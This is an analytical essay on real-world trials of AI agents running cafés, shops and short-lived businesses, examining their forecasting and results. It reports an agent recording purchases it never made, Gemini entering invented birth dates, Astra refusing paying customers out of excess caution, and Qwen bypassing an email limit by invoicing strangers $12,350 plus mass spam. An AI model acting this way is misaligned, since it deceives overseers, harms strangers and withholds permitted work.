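Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the ordering problems were probably due to the model's limited context window. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account. This fits the repeated orders well and would also explain some of the excess stock, if Mona bought the same things several times.

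Mona also made mistakes that forgetting doesn't explain. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that they would probably explode. Mona may not have known at first what equipment the kitchen had, but it wrongly predicted that the oven would cook the eggs. It made another wrong prediction when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling and it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

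The bread orders are more ambiguous. Brooks reports that Mona sometimes bought far too much and on other days missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Missing a deadline isn't a forecasting error. Buying too much may be one, but even a perfect forecast of average demand leaves some waste. If a café sells an average of 20 sandwiches a day and customers come independently, sales will fall outside the range of 16 to 24 on about a third of days. To tell bad luck from bad forecasting, Andon Labs would need to record Mona's forecast of sandwich sales before each order.

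Notes only partly make up for an agent's forgetting, because the agent can write down something false. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Dozens of requests arrived at once, and Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time. Relying on a false note is worse than having no note, because an agent without one would have a reason to check whether it had placed the order.

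### Sales after the opening

The café took in about $4,659 in its first fourteen days. Mona negotiated two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If Andon Labs counted both as revenue, they made up 27% of the total. The deals show some commercial skill, but they are of little use for predicting how many people will buy coffee on an ordinary day.

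By 11 May, sales had reached a little over $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money went to one-time costs. If the deposit came out of the same budget, it alone would account for most of the spending, so the remaining balance is weak evidence of how well Mona managed the business.

The café's results in the autumn are more informative. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model match or exceed the revenue, so the café couldn't have made a profit even if the rent, wages and coffee had been free. At that rate, with two napkins per purchase, 6,000 napkins would last most of a year.

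It isn't clear how much of this is Mona's fault. Andon Labs signed the lease, so people chose the location, and many new cafés struggle. Some early customers came to see a café run by AI, which may have made later demand hard for anyone to predict.

Andon Labs also runs a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna, powered by Claude, started with $100,000. By mid-September, after about five months, $60,000 was left. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, and a mixture of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers for sale. One visit is weak evidence, but the choice of stock suggests that Luna predicted demand poorly, since it should have been able to learn from months of sales records what its customers didn't want. Luna also made errors of memory or vision, repeatedly mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for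 a loose coaster and asking the clerk to remove it.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest trial, Make Me a Million-Bench, used much stronger models. Andon Labs published the results on 5 December 2026. Agents invented their own businesses and tried to make a profit from real customers. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each one. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, email and a browser, and its agent could create other agents to help.

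The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. They could not contact potential customers uninvited. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy, and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs allowed no human help.

All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales, took in $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. The table combines Faisal's figures with the results for each business on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Spending is the loss plus the revenue.

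| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $256 |

Claude found customers for four of its five businesses. One of them, Rescheck Desk, sold energy-code reports that builders need for permits. It spent about $450 and made four sales worth $316, for a loss of $134. Two more sales at $79 each would have made it profitable if they had added no costs. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales worth $338 but lost $503, the largest loss of all 15 businesses. It would have needed three more orders to break even.

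All 12 sales came through Google Ads. The ban on uninvited contact and the short time limit left the agents few other ways to reach customers, since a new website takes time to build a reputation or appear in search results. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. The lower rate may reflect weak websites or poorly chosen adverts. It may also reflect how new the businesses were, since most businesses in such an average have been open for longer than three days.

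Gemini's losses seem to come more from misjudging demand. It spent almost as much as Claude and made one sale. It was also the most independent of the three, completing tasks that the others passed to a person, but it did this partly by breaking rules that the others followed. It promised customers things it didn't yet have, and it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, where Claude refused to make a false statement about identity.

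### The case for doing nothing

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. Its businesses lost an average of $89, including $65 spent on advertising, and one of them, Gathered Portrait, lost $254. Faisal quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". That is not quite right, because a business that did nothing would not have lost money.

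Whether advertising pays depends on a short sum:

profit per click = (share of visitors who buy × profit on each sale) − cost of the click

Claude's businesses made 11 sales at a rate of 1.7%, which implies about 650 clicks. They therefore took in about $1.07 per click and spent about $2.63, counting all costs. With an average sale of $63, they needed just over 4% of visitors to buy in order to break even. An agent that performed as well as a typical human-run business would still have made a small loss. It was therefore reasonable to forecast that advertising would lose money in this contest, and the results of all three models support that forecast.

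But Astra could not see the other models' results, and its own sales were weak evidence. If its clicks cost about as much as Claude's, $65 bought each business around 25 visitors. A business that sells to 4% of its visitors would have a 36% chance of making no sales to the first 25. Together, the five businesses would have had about 125 visitors, and at a 4% rate the chance that none of them bought anything would be less than 1%. That would be strong evidence of a lower rate if the five businesses had sold similar things and accepted every order.

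Astra interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. This was excess caution, and it also made sales a poor measure of demand, because an agent that refuses willing customers could wrongly conclude from its low sales that nobody wants to buy. Astra also declined to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and it asked for human help 21 times in a contest that allowed none. Some of this caution would be sensible in a normal job, since a company may well want an agent to ask before it signs a contract.

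The forecast also covered only a 77-hour contest. A real company can spend money on finding out what sells, then earn it back over months from repeat orders and better adverts. In the contest, an agent had only a few hours left to use what it learned in the first three days. Changing the deadline would be the easiest way to check whether Astra's inactivity came from a forecast. An agent that held back because it had calculated that it couldn't recover the cost in time should spend more when it has six months. If it still did almost nothing, general caution would be the better explanation. Andon Labs could also ask each agent to write down its expected click cost and purchase rate before it opened, and compare them with the results.

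Five businesses per model are too few to rank the models firmly, especially in the weeks before Christmas, when unusual products sell. Six more reports from Rescheck Desk, at no extra cost, would have cut Claude's average loss to about $108 per business, close to Astra's.

### Spam, invoices and long sleeps

The company Bottleneck Labs has run two small trials with far fewer restrictions. In July, its *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* described a single 24-hour run in which the agent managed an existing iPhone app. The agent's engineering was good, but the app earned no new revenue. Many of the agent's problems came from its environment, such as bot detection that kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt and login errors that kept it from buying adverts. It then spent $99.50 on 50 paid testers to raise the number of users, and offered them an incentive to buy the product.

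In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times and finally made it free. These changes were guesses about demand, and the agent couldn't learn from them because no price stayed in place long enough, or reached enough people, to show whether it was a good one. The number of users rose only from 61 to 66 during the whole run.

The September trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing from customers. Together they sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam. When Qwen 3.8 reached its email limit, it began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, because Stripe would email them to the recipients. The model billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

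Qwen correctly predicted that the invoices would get past the limit, but it misjudged how the recipients would react or gave their reaction too little weight. It considered whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate sales action. The resulting complaints, which were easy to foresee, ended its business.

Almost every agent also spent most of its time asleep, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight. The seven businesses had only 11 genuine visitors between them. Even with a 4% purchase rate, 11 visitors would produce no sales about 64% of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence that these agents struggled to find customers honestly, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone would have wanted their products.

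### Evidence of a profit

The second phase of Project Vend is the closest documented case of a profitable business run by an agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* says that new models and tools made it profitable, and Anthropic's chart of weekly margins supports this for the later weeks. Anthropic is more guarded, joking that the shop expanded abroad before it could reliably make money even on its most popular items.

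People also did a lot of the work. They delivered the goods, stocked the shelves, and got the agents out of some of their agreements with customers. Claudius had to check with a person before every purchase. The shop was in an office full of curious colleagues. A positive margin doesn't show that an independent business could cover all of this, or the model's fees, which on many days are as high as the Stockholm café's revenue.

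Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is more optimistic. In June he told *Fortune* that the vending machine in Anthropic's office had done so well that it became boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. He has direct experience, but he also has a commercial interest, since his company offers a platform for running businesses with agents. He acknowledged that agents do better in simple operations, and that cafés and shops are messier because they involve contractors, staff and regulators. This fits the results so far. The vending machine sells a small range of goods to people who are already in the building, while Mona and Luna have to work out how to attract strangers.

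Strong results in simulation haven't yet carried over to these harder businesses. The best agents made a good profit in Andon Labs' simulated year, but that simulation supplies customers automatically. In Make Me a Million-Bench, the businesses had to pay to get their first visitor, and most never made a sale.

None of these trials had people run the same business under the same conditions. A person might also lose money in a new café, and almost anyone might fail to build a profitable company in 77 hours. In MerchantBench's simulated shop, beginners earned far more than the agents, which nobody could have known from the agents' results alone. Andon Labs could give 15 people $1,000 each, with the same rules, tools and deadline. If they also lost about $180 on average, the agents' losses would mainly reflect how hard it is to start a business in three days.
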